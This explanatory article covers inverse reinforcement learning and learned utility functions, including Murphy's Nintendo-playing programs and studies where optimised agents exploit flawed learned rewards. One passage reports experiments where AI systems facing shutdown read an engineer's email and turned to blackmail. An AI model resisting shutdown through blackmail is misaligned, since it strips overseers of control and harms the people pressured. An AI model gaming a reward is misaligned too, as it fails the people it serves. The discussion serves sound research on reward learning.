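# Learning a person's utility function from behaviour, and testing it against human judgement

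## Why infer a person's utility function instead of writing one down?

Utility-function learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from what they do. A program takes a record of someone driving, playing a game or choosing between products, and computes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or course of events, higher for those the person prefers. A machine can then act to bring about outcomes with high numbers. The best-known version in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists have older versions.

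People infer utility functions because rules written by hand easily go wrong, but inferred rules go wrong too. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that learned what "winning" means from a short recording of his Nintendo play, and it later sent Mario into a pit. Anyone who infers a utility function therefore needs a way to check it against the person's judgement.

### Objectives that leave something out

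In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and a rule that looks reasonable can reward behaviour nobody wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in which a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

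The machine is working as designed. The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded the act of cleaning. Rewarding a clean floor instead would stop the dumping, but it would not account for noise at three in the morning or an earring on the carpet. The designer would have to think of each of these in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat King Midas's wish as the same kind of problem, and quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire."

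For many tasks it is hard to know how to begin writing a utility function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning work, borrows the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what should earn points. The survey also cites a car-racing study in which programs rewarded for their lap times matched human speed but used fundamentally different control patterns. The lap-time reward left out whatever else the human drivers were trading off against speed.

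When a program infers the objective, the person's behaviour gives it evidence about things the designer never thought to list, and it can revise its estimate as more evidence comes in. A program with a fixed objective can't correct it this way. The vacuum robot treats its written rule as all that counts, so no observation of an annoyed owner could show it that the rule was a mistake.

### One small game

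The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. A character stands in a corridor. One step to the left is a door worth 4 points, and three steps to the right is a door worth 6. Going through either door ends the game.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here is the square the character stands on. An *action* is a move left or right. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "always go right". A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, such as a single playthrough. The *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, which here is 6 for the right door, 4 for the left door and 0 for an ordinary step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so it is 6 for walking right and 4 for walking left.

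Later rewards may count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the right-hand door is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86, still more than the 4 from turning left. With a factor of 0.8 it is worth only 3.84, so the character should turn left.

A utility function can rank whole playthroughs by any criterion, such as whether the character visited every square. A reward function is a narrower kind of utility function that gives each step a number and adds the numbers up over time. Most IRL research aims to infer reward functions.

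Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers which rewards would make it sensible. For example, a player might walk right, past the nearer door, to reach a farther one. Rewards of 6 for the farther door and 4 for the nearer one would explain this, but so would 60 and 4, and one playthrough isn't enough to tell which pair is right. The inferred function is called a *learned utility function*, and it may differ from what the player values.

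### What the numbers mean

Utility has no natural unit or zero. If every score in the corridor doubles, the doors are worth 12 and 8, and the player should do exactly what they did before. The same is true if we add 5 to each final score.

The formal version concerns gambles, called lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them, meaning that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. That function is unique "up to positive affine transformation", so replacing *u* with *a·u + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, represents the same preferences. A lottery that gives outcome *i* with probability *pᵢ* has expected utility Σ *pᵢuᵢ*. After the replacement it has Σ *pᵢ(a·uᵢ + b)*, which equals *a*·Σ *pᵢuᵢ*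 + *b*, because the probabilities sum to 1. Every lottery's expected utility is multiplied by the same *a* and shifted by the same *b*, which preserves their order when *a* is positive and reverses it when *a* is negative.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In an example from LessWrong's entry *utility function*, the gap from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% of the gap from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate fit that description. They imply that the person is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a gamble with a 5/8 chance of chocolate and a 3/8 chance of nothing. Doubling the utilities and adding 5 gives 5, 15 and 21. The gamble is then worth 5/8 × 21 + 3/8 × 5 = 15, the same as vanilla, so the person is still indifferent.

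With reward functions, however, adding a constant to every step can change the best policy if games end at different times. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) try to fix this problem in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*. If every step in the corridor loses 2 points, walking left returns 4 − 2 = 2 and walking right returns 6 − 6 = 0, so the nearer door becomes the better one. If every step gains a large enough bonus instead, the character does best by pacing up and down and never leaving. Two learned reward functions that differ only by a constant are therefore interchangeable in some settings but not in others.

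### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists had the idea first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". This approach, called revealed preference, was very influential at the time, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted the radical part of his proposal. Whether preferences are defined as choices matters for testing a learned utility function. A function that reproduces a person's choices can still be wrong about the person if choices are only evidence of preferences, but not if preferences simply are choices.

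Later economists turned the idea into statistical models. Rawat and Rust trace one line of this work from Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of single choices to John Rust's 1987 models of choices made over time, where today's decision affects tomorrow's options. Control engineers had a related problem, dating back to Rudolf Kalman in 1964, of finding the objective for which a given controller is optimal.

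Stuart Russell posed the question for machine learning in 1998. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated it as the computational problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested that a machine could use this to acquire a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what an animal or a person is optimising. They also encountered a problem that the field still faces, which is that the same behaviour is optimal for many different reward functions.

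Rawat and Rust argue that economists and computer scientists have been working on the same problem, with similar mathematics but for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, while IRL researchers mostly want to train machines.

### Copying, inferring and adopting

A machine can do three different things with a record of someone's behaviour, and people often run them together.

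In imitation learning, a program copies a person's behaviour by fitting a rule from states to actions, called a policy, as it would for any other prediction task. This does not require assuming that the person acted well or wanted anything in particular.

A system can infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, which is in effect a hypothesis about what the person wanted. This requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to wants, usually that the person acts optimally or close to it.

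A robot that infers a person's wants can adopt them as its own, but this is rarely what anyone is after. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of coffee. Human behaviour, especially in the morning, often conveys a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this desire through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but nobody needs a robot that wants coffee. They instead give the robot a fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, which it gets better at as it learns the human's reward function. They model this as a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

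This set-up also shows a weakness of passive observation. A person who makes coffee efficiently never demonstrates where the backup supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. A person trying to teach would stop and explain, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

More recently, at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, Russell warned that developers who train systems on vast amounts of human writing and speech are in effect producing "imitation humans", as Hindustan Times reported in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people behind that data want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and Russell expects systems that imitate them to end up with the same objectives. As evidence of a drive for self-preservation, Russell pointed to experiments in which systems that believed an engineer was about to switch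 them off went through the engineer's email and resorted to blackmail.

Those experiments do not establish what causes the behaviour. A system could resist being switched off because it has absorbed a human habit, or because it has worked out that it cannot finish its task once it is off. Either way, the difference between inferring and copying matters, because an assistant that has inferred that a person wants to stay alive has a reason to look after that person, while one that has copied the behaviour of people who want to stay alive may start looking after itself.

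### What a goal offers that a habit does not

The main argument for inference is that a person's goals carry over to new situations better than their habits do. Ng and Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line when it explains inverse reinforcement learning using self-driving cars. If someone swaps the two doors in the corridor game, a program that copied "always go right" walks three steps to collect 4 points, while a program that learned what each door is worth turns left.

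Rawat and Rust describe a more demanding case, from 2018 work by Justin Fu and colleagues. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while the ant given a reward function learned through a form of IRL developed a new crawling gait. The learned reward gave the ant a goal to practise towards once its old way of walking had stopped working, though it did not specify the new gait.

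Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so economists could not learn directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under others. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

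However, Rawat and Rust warn that a learned reward function may not transfer if it mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic happens to move. A car that does well in the city may then fail on country roads, much as one that only imitates drivers would.

The other argument is that a program that learns a person's goal can become more skilled than that person, whereas an imitator aims to copy what the person did, including the mistakes. In chess the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that practised against themselves to maximise it now beat the best human players. A program that inferred from a mediocre player's games that the goal is checkmate could, in principle, go on to beat that player. But it would have to recognise the player's blunders as mistakes. If it assumed that the player chose optimally, it would infer that a player who lost a queen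 by accident had wanted to lose it.

### Is there one utility function to find?

To infer a person's utility function from behaviour, we have to assume that one underlies it. Chess gives us reason to doubt the usual assumption that people optimise perfectly. Rawat and Rust observe that programs beat every human, so humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. They find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly.

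Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases and goals together, also had doubts about the original motivation. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, he recalled the argument that a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility, so it needed the right utility function, and IRL was a natural way to get one. He no longer agreed with that argument by then.

Shah's example of a human bias shows that a person's preferences can be hard to model. Asked today, a person may prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but 30 days later take one chocolate immediately rather than wait another day for two. No constant rate of discounting produces this reversal. If each day of delay multiplies value by *γ*, today's comparison is between *γ*³¹·*u*(2) and *γ*³⁰·*u*(1). Dividing both by *γ*³⁰ leaves *γ·u*(2) against *u*(1), the same comparison as on day 30, so the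 preference should not flip. It can flip if value falls off as 1/(1 + *k* × days). With *k* = 2, and two chocolates worth twice as much as one, the person prefers two chocolates when asked today (2/63 against 1/61) but one chocolate when asked on day 30 (2/3 against 1).

One response is to keep the stable utility function and attribute the reversal to faulty planning. That may be right for chocolate, but it requires deciding which choice was the mistake. A program that learned only from the choice on the first day would order two chocolates and make the person wait, while one that learned only from day 30 would hand over a single chocolate at once. Both would fit their data perfectly, so someone would have to ask the person which program serves them.

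## How did a program learn to play Nintendo games from a recording of a person?

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs that together learn to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. They rely on the assumption that some numbers in the console's memory go up as the player does well, and that winning means making them go up. Learnfun uses the recording to identify these numbers, and Playfun then searches for button presses that raise them. Tom Murphy presented the paper on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a satirical computer-science conference, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real".

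### Numbers that go up

The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. With so little room, game programmers usually kept each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and another the current level. Learnfun copies all 2,048 bytes at every frame of the recording, 60 times a second. It receives no picture or sound, and it has no description of what any byte stands for.

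Murphy's Mario recording was about 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute. Mario reached the second level at around frame 3,100, so the recording included at most about fifteen seconds of play beyond the first level.

A single byte often can't track progress. Mario goes through levels 1-1 to 1-4 and then enters 2-1, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 when he reaches a new world. The pair (world, level) keeps rising if we compare the worlds first, then the levels if the worlds are equal. This is lexicographic ordering, the rule dictionaries use to order words. Formally, (*w*₁, *ℓ*₁) comes before (*w*₂, *ℓ*₂) if *w*₁ < *w*₂, or if *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *ℓ*₁ < *ℓ*₂. In a longer list of bytes, the first byte that differs determines the order. The same rule handles a score that takes up several bytes, and it can combine unrelated facts, such as the world, the level and Mario's position on the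 screen.

Learnfun looks for lists of bytes that go up in this sense. Murphy sets three conditions:

- A list is *valid* if it never goes down from one frame to the next.
- It is *tight* if every byte in it does some work, meaning that at least once the byte rises while all the bytes before it stay the same. This keeps out bytes that never change, which could otherwise sit anywhere in the list.
- It is *maximal* if no further byte can go on the end without breaking one of the other two conditions.

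### The algorithm on three bytes

Suppose the memory has only three bytes, a world number, a level number and a clock, and the recording has four frames.

| Frame | World | Level | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Learnfun starts with an empty list of bytes, so all frames start out tied. At each step it considers only pairs of consecutive frames that are still tied under the current list. A byte is a candidate if its value never falls from the first frame to the second in any of these pairs and rises in at least one. Learnfun adds a randomly chosen candidate to the end of the list and repeats until no candidates remain.

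At the first step every neighbouring pair of frames is tied. The world and the clock are both candidates because each rises at least once and never falls. The level falls from 4 to 1 between frames 2 and 3, which rules it out for now. If learnfun picks the world, the remaining ties are frames 1 and 2, and frames 3 and 4. The level rises in the first pair and stays the same in the second, so it becomes a candidate. Its fall no longer matters, because the world already puts frame 3 after frame 2. Once learnfun adds the level, only frames 3 and 4 are tied, and the clock separates them. The finished list is (world, level, clock), and its values in the four frames are (1, 3, 7), (1, 4, 8), (2, 1, 9) and (2, 1, 10).

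But learnfun could just as well have picked the clock first. The clock rises at every frame, so it leaves no ties and nothing can follow it in the list. The list containing only the clock is valid, tight and maximal, but it measures only the passing of time. A third possible result is (world, clock). The three conditions don't favour the list a player would choose.

The real lists have the same weakness. Murphy prints one, learned from the whole Mario recording, that contains 43 bytes. The level number comes 33rd, so it counts only when the 32 bytes before it are tied. The world number is missing, presumably because Mario never left World 1 and the byte never changed. Murphy considers this list a poor objective because its value stays flat for long stretches and climbs smoothly during the transitions between levels, when the game ignores the player's buttons. He suspects the climbing bytes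 are timers.

### Slices and weights

The rule that a list may never go down is also too strict for a whole recording. Mario's horizontal position mostly increases, but it decreases when the player steps back to get round an obstacle. Murphy therefore runs the algorithm many times on different slices of the recording, leaving out everything before the first button press.

Murphy generates 50 orderings from the whole recording, which suit values that never fall, such as the score. He adds three from each tenth of the recording to catch stretches with unusual goals, such as a swimming level. The rest come from every 100th, 250th or 1,000th frame, with different starting points. Sampling this sparsely often skips brief steps backwards but still captures slow progress. Judging by the graphs, Murphy thought these widely spaced frames gave the best objectives.

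An ordering that works in its own slice of the recording may do badly elsewhere, so Learnfun gives each ordering a weight. It lists the distinct values the ordering takes over the recording, from lowest to highest. A frame's *value fraction* is the position of its value in that list, counting from 0, divided by the length of the list. The weight is the last frame's value fraction minus the first frame's, or 0 if the difference is negative.

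In the toy example, (world, level, clock) takes four distinct values, with fractions 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so its weight is 0.75. In a longer recording, an ordering that rises steadily gets a weight close to 1. Suppose learnfun had processed a slice containing only frames 1 and 2, in which the level alone goes up. Over the full recording the level runs 3, 4, 1, 1, with fractions 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 0. Its weight would be −1/3, so learnfun would disable it.

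The clock on its own gets 0.75, the same as the sensible list. The weighting removes orderings that end lower than they began, but it doesn't distinguish progress from the passing of time.

### Habits copied from the player

Learnfun also cuts the person's recorded button presses into chunks of ten frames, a sixth of a second each, and counts how often each chunk occurs. Murphy calls these chunks *motifs*. For Mario, most are inputs like "hold right" and "hold right and jump". The project therefore uses the orderings to guess the person's goal and the motifs to imitate their habits.

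Murphy needed the habits because searching over raw button presses failed. On each frame, his first version tried all 256 (2⁸) combinations of the eight buttons, kept whichever raised the objectives most, and moved on. At best, Mario twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely affects progress on the next frame.

### How playfun looks ahead

Choosing the best motif at each step worked better, but Mario kept getting into situations he couldn't escape. Once he is running at a nearby Goomba, a small walking enemy, it may be too late to jump. The memory barely changes until some time after he dies, so a program that looks only at the next moment cannot detect the danger.

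Playfun looks further ahead using an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save the exact state of a game and return to it, and the same button presses from the same state always lead to the same result. Playfun keeps 40 *futures*, which are planned sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, at first put together at random from motifs. Each round settles the next ten frames of play:

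1. Playfun takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. It tries each move in the emulator, and then tries all 40 futures from wherever that move leads. It scores each result by comparing the final memory with the memory at the start of the round.
3. It commits to the move with the best prospects, counting only the futures in which the objectives go up. The good future stays on the list, so playfun can follow it in later rounds without having to find it again.
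4. It also scores each future by how well it did across all the moves. It drops the five worst, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, and extends any that have become too short.

This takes a lot of computing. Testing forty moves against forty futures takes up to 1,600 trial runs for every ten frames of play. If a run averages 400 frames, at about half a millisecond per frame, each round of tests takes 320 seconds of processor time, or 27 seconds when twelve processes share the work. A thousand frames of play take a hundred rounds, or about three quarters of an hour. Murphy's own figure is close to this rough estimate, at about an hour for 1,000 frames, which is 16 seconds of play. In his instructions for the software, reproduced on the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, he mentions runs of many days for a few minutes of play.

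The clock problem came back during the search. Sometimes the motif "press no buttons" gained so much weight that every future consisted of waiting, because the frame counters and the byte that tracks the music go up whatever the player does. To prevent this, Murphy limited how much weight a motif could gain and kept some futures completely random.

Every so often, Playfun also returns to a saved point, typically several hundred frames earlier, and looks for better button presses than the ones it made from there. It tries random presses, the old presses with left and right swapped, and the old presses with some buttons or whole stretches removed. It compares each new ending with the old one by adding up the weights of the orderings that rose and subtracting the weights of those that fell.

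That comparison is a weighted vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three orderings with equal weights rank three states, from worst to best, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put B above A, two put C above B, and two put A above C. No assignment of a single number to each state can reproduce this cycle, so Murphy's weighted orderings are a utility function only in a loose sense. He warns that his minus sign isn't ordinary subtraction and tells the reader to "just roll with it".

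### A bug in the weights

Level 1-2 held Murphy up for about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing. Partway through the level is a ledge with four coins. Coins add to the score, so Mario would jump up to get them and then stay in the dead end, hopping against a wall until time ran out. Murphy added backtracking to fix this, but it didn't help. During a trip, he left the program running with unusually generous settings. It spent about a thousand hours of processor time repeatedly reaching the ledge, running out of time, losing all its lives and starting over.

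While writing the paper, Murphy noticed a fault in how his code calculated the weights. It treated the value fraction before the first frame as 0, so each ordering's weight was its final value fraction. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.6 got a weight of 0.6, the same as one that climbed from 0 to 0.6. The correct formula would have given the falling ordering a weight of 0.

After this fix, Mario jumped up for the coins, came back down almost at once and finished the level on the first try. He then jumped straight into a pit at the start of level 1-3 because of what the learned objective left out.

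This was one developer's experience with one game, and Murphy had run the corrected version on 1-2 only about three times. Still, it led him to think that a simpler search might be enough and that the problem lay in the orderings and their weights. Backtracking could not have fixed these, because playfun used the same faulty weights to score every alternative.

### Results by game

Murphy then ran the programs on six other games, using the settings he had tuned for Mario and a short recording of himself playing each game. He reports every game he tried, including the failures.

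In Super Mario Bros., playfun beat level 1-1 every time and 1-2 consistently, but had only limited success in 1-3. It also exploited a bug. Mario bounced off one Goomba and up into the feet of another, which should have killed him. But he had just passed the top of his jump, and the game counts a collision as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. The extra bounce carried him up to a platform he would otherwise have missed.

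In the speedrunning forum thread *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, one member pointed out that an older program, BisqBot, had got several worlds into the same game. Patashu replied that BisqBot's author had to specify that moving right and collecting power-ups were good and that dying was bad. Murphy's program instead worked out its goals from a recording of someone playing.

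**Adventure Island** is another game about running to the right, and playfun beat several levels of it. It let rocks hit the hero, Master Higgins, until he had almost no health left, and then played carefully. It sometimes made him jump into holes, as it did with Mario, and lost his last life by jumping into a skull surrounded by fireballs.

In Pac-Man, the score is a good guide and there is no time limit. Playfun chased ghosts down corridors and turned straight into them, because it had tried the moves in the emulator and found that the ghosts would change direction in time. Eventually Pac-Man was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures Playfun simulated reached one. With nothing to aim for, he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots left.

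*The Karate Kid* showed a limit of the basic assumption, because the player wins by bringing the opponent's health down and learnfun can only follow bytes that go up. The hero used up his strongest kicks on the weakest opponents and often punched at nobody. Even so, he reached the last of the four fights in the opening tournament, while Murphy's recording covered only the first two. He and the final opponent reached zero health at the same moment, which the game counts as a loss.

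Playfun's progress in **Bubble Bobble** surprised Murphy, because the game takes place on single screens with no direction to run in. His recording stopped at the beginning of level 4, and playfun reached level 5. It also learned to pause. The motifs included the START button because it is needed to start the game, and in Bubble Bobble it also pauses play. On its last life, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, trying one set of futures after another until it found a good one, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession.

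**Color a Dinosaur** has no goal for a person or a program to discover, and playfun coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random.

In Tetris, where the player packs falling blocks into complete rows, playfun completed no rows. Placing a block earns a few points, so Murphy suspects that playfun counted stacking blocks quickly as progress. Just before the last block would have ended the game, playfun pressed pause and left the game paused.

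The pause in Bubble Bobble gave the search time to find a way out. In Tetris there was no way out, but a paused game can't be lost, and some of the counters may have kept rising. In his instructions, Murphy suggests editing the recording so that START appears only once, at the beginning, though he allows that some people might consider this cheating. He adds that if the program pauses a lot, "it probably has no idea what it's doing".

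The method also worked beyond these first games. Murphy reported in *Learnfun and Playfun* that, for a later talk, it ran unmodified on dozens of games, with some results impressive and others "hilariously bad".

### What readers on LessWrong made of it

Murphy's video soon reached LessWrong, a forum whose members had long been interested in the risks of AI. In the 2013 thread *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, readers discussed whether the program paused Tetris because it didn't search far enough ahead. One thought a deeper search would have found the points for completing rows. Another replied that the program would still have paused just before losing.

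Someone also suggested trying Doom, a shooting game where the number of enemies killed is an obvious thing to count. The reply was that Murphy's program had to find its own measure of progress in the raw memory. If a person chooses what to count, the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning.

One reader was struck that the program learned its objective from human behaviour, and wondered whether the paper counted as research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals agree with ours. Another asked what was friendly about it. The first person to reply agreed that it wasn't friendly and gave the pit as an example, since the learned utility function rated the jump as good and people don't. Earlier warnings of this kind, such as the machine that optimises for smiling faces, had been thought experiments. This person wrote that the paper provided a "practical, experimentally testable benchmark for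 utility function learning", along with a working but imperfect solution.

The same reply was too generous in crediting Murphy with the goal of making the program friendly. His stated goals are that the objective should be "amusingly elegant" and that nothing should be customised to a particular game. He watched the results and described them, but did not measure how often the learned objective agreed with a player's judgement. A benchmark would need that measurement and a set of cases to apply it to.

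Another reader answered the question about friendliness with "Nothing," and thought the program was mostly useful as a reply to people who insist that their AI would never do anything so stupid. The reader argued that it would, for the same reason that it sometimes does something brilliant. Jumping up at a Goomba looks as foolish to a person as jumping into a pit, so a program that ruled out foolish-looking moves would never have found the stomp.

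## Why did the learned objective approve a jump into a pit?

Mario finished level 1-2 cleanly on his first try after Murphy corrected the weights, then jumped into a pit that Murphy calls trivial, the first in level 1-3.

Murphy didn't investigate the jump, but he offers a tentative explanation. Falling in sends Mario back only a single screen, so he loses little progress, and the objective doesn't include the number of lives. The other futures that playfun had found were probably going badly, because 1-3 demands a lot of jumping. If Murphy is right, jumping into the pit scored higher than anything else the program had tried.

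According to this explanation, the objective ignored lives and the search failed to find anything better than the jump. A small calculation shows how these two faults interact.

### The price of a life

Suppose Mario is standing at a gap. If he jumps, he has a 0.6 chance of clearing it and gaining 10 points of progress. Otherwise he falls and loses 2 points of progress and one life. He could also take a safe route and gain 4 points.

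If only progress counts, the jump is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 points, which beats the safe route. If a life is also worth 20 points, a fall loses 22 points and the jump is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 22 = −2.8, so Mario should take the safe route.

If a life is worth *L* points, the jump is worth 5.2 − 0.4*L* points, which is less than 4 when *L* is more than 3. Leaving lives out of the objective sets *L* to 0, which at this gap gives the right answer for a player who values a life at 2 points but the wrong answer for one who values it at 4. A learned objective can therefore omit something a person cares about and still agree with that person most of the time.

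Playfun could try the jump in the emulator and check where Mario ended up, so it didn't have to weigh a 40% chance of falling. In the example, a guaranteed fall scores −2, which is worse than the safe route, but playfun can choose only among the futures it has found. If the safe route isn't one of them and all the others score below −2, playfun chooses the fall. If a life were worth 20 points, the fall would score −22, and almost any future in which Mario survived would score higher.

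### Five causes

The pit jump could have had several causes, and Murphy's other games help to tell them apart.

The learned function may leave out something the person values. Learnfun adds a byte to an ordering only if the byte rises during the recording, so the lives counter could qualify only if Murphy picked up an extra life. In Bubble Bobble, the hero wasted his lives at first. Murphy saw this in several games where the character reappears quickly, which makes dying look like a fast way to reach another part of the screen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a machine that optimises some of the things a person values and ignores the rest can drive the person's true utility arbitrarily low. Further gains in what the machine optimises are worth less and less to the person, while the losses in everything else keep growing.

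**The form of the function may prevent it from representing the right objective.** Learnfun can only follow bytes that go up, so it could not have learned to lower the opponent's health from any recording of *The Karate Kid*. Likewise, if Murphy had died repeatedly in his Mario recording, the lives counter would only have fallen, and learnfun would still not have used it. Murphy suggests giving each byte its own direction, up or down, but he worries that almost any short recording would then fit some ordering.

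The recording may also contain **no examples of the bad outcome**. Murphy thought the hero of Adventure Island probably jumped into holes for the same reason as Mario. A minute of good play gives little evidence of how bad dying is. Murphy thought a recording of a person dying would help in many ways, but he didn't want to complicate what the program learns. A related problem arises when two things always occur together. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can confuse running right with getting the coin.

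**The search may not look far enough ahead.** Playfun failed at Pac-Man for this reason once the last dots were out of the search's reach. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly until the screen was nearly full, then briefly played a little more sensibly, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. This also matters for pits, because most of the harm from a fall shows up in the memory only when Mario reappears. Murphy points out that the program can avoid death only if its longest futures extend past this delay.

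Finally, **a strong search reaches situations that the person never recorded**. The stomp on the Goomba above Mario's head turned out well, but the learned objective had no evidence about such situations, so it was a matter of luck whether its scores there matched what a player would want.

Using the learned objective to score both the fall and a person's safe run through the start of 1-3 would help show whether the objective or the search caused the jump. If the fall scored higher, a better search would not have prevented the jump. If the safe run scored higher, the objective was good enough in this case and playfun had failed to find that run. Murphy doesn't report trying this, but later researchers ran a similar check on simulated robots.

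### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) taught programs a reward function from pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labelled. The labels came from a known "true" reward, so the researchers could measure how far the learned reward departed from it. They used 52,326 pairs for each of three tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch. They tested each learned reward on new pairs, then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

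| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded trajectory brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward was based on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, instead of the absolute distance. It correctly scored feeding above spilling the food, but it scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head even higher. In the recorded data for the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

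In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than it gave the robot trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4. Poor training of the robots therefore doesn't explain these failures, and a better search would only have found more of the same behaviour.

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, which occurs when a learned reward has a low error on test data but produces poor behaviour when a program optimises it. For example, a learned function might score 99 of 100 possible moves correctly, with values from 0 to 4, but give 5 to a fall into a pit whose true value is −20. The function ranks 98% of the 4,950 pairs of moves correctly, because it gets only the 99 pairs that include the pit wrong. But a program that maximises the function picks the pit every time. Its *regret*, the true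 value it loses by acting on the learned function instead of the true one, is 4 − (−20) = 24. If the test data came from a player who never fell, the function would score 100% on the test and the regret would still be 24.

Average error measures how accurate a function is on typical cases, but an optimiser picks the option with the highest score, which may be high only by mistake. The largest error does limit the regret. If no score is off by more than *ε*, the regret is at most 2*ε*, because the best option's score can be at most *ε* too low and the chosen option's at most *ε* too high. But to rely on this limit, someone would have to check the error on every option the program could reach, including those that no person has ever tried.

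More accuracy on the test data didn't reliably help either. When Tien and colleagues made the preference labels noisy, some reward models that were 99.5% accurate on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and were 98.5% accurate. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model could observe the spoon but not the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. Another robot that couldn't observe the food either, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The missing information therefore kept the reward model from learning what the task was, even though a robot could do the task without it.

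### What happens when a program pushes harder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found the same problem in video games. Their agents learned rewards for nine Atari games from expert play and from comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons in place of a person. The researchers then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, so the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

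*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) asserts that an optimised policy will "inevitably" exploit the inaccuracies in a learned reward. The Atari results support a weaker claim, since the drop was severe in only three of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues also found no lasting exploitation when the comparisons continued during training, because the judge could penalise the use of a loophole soon after it began.

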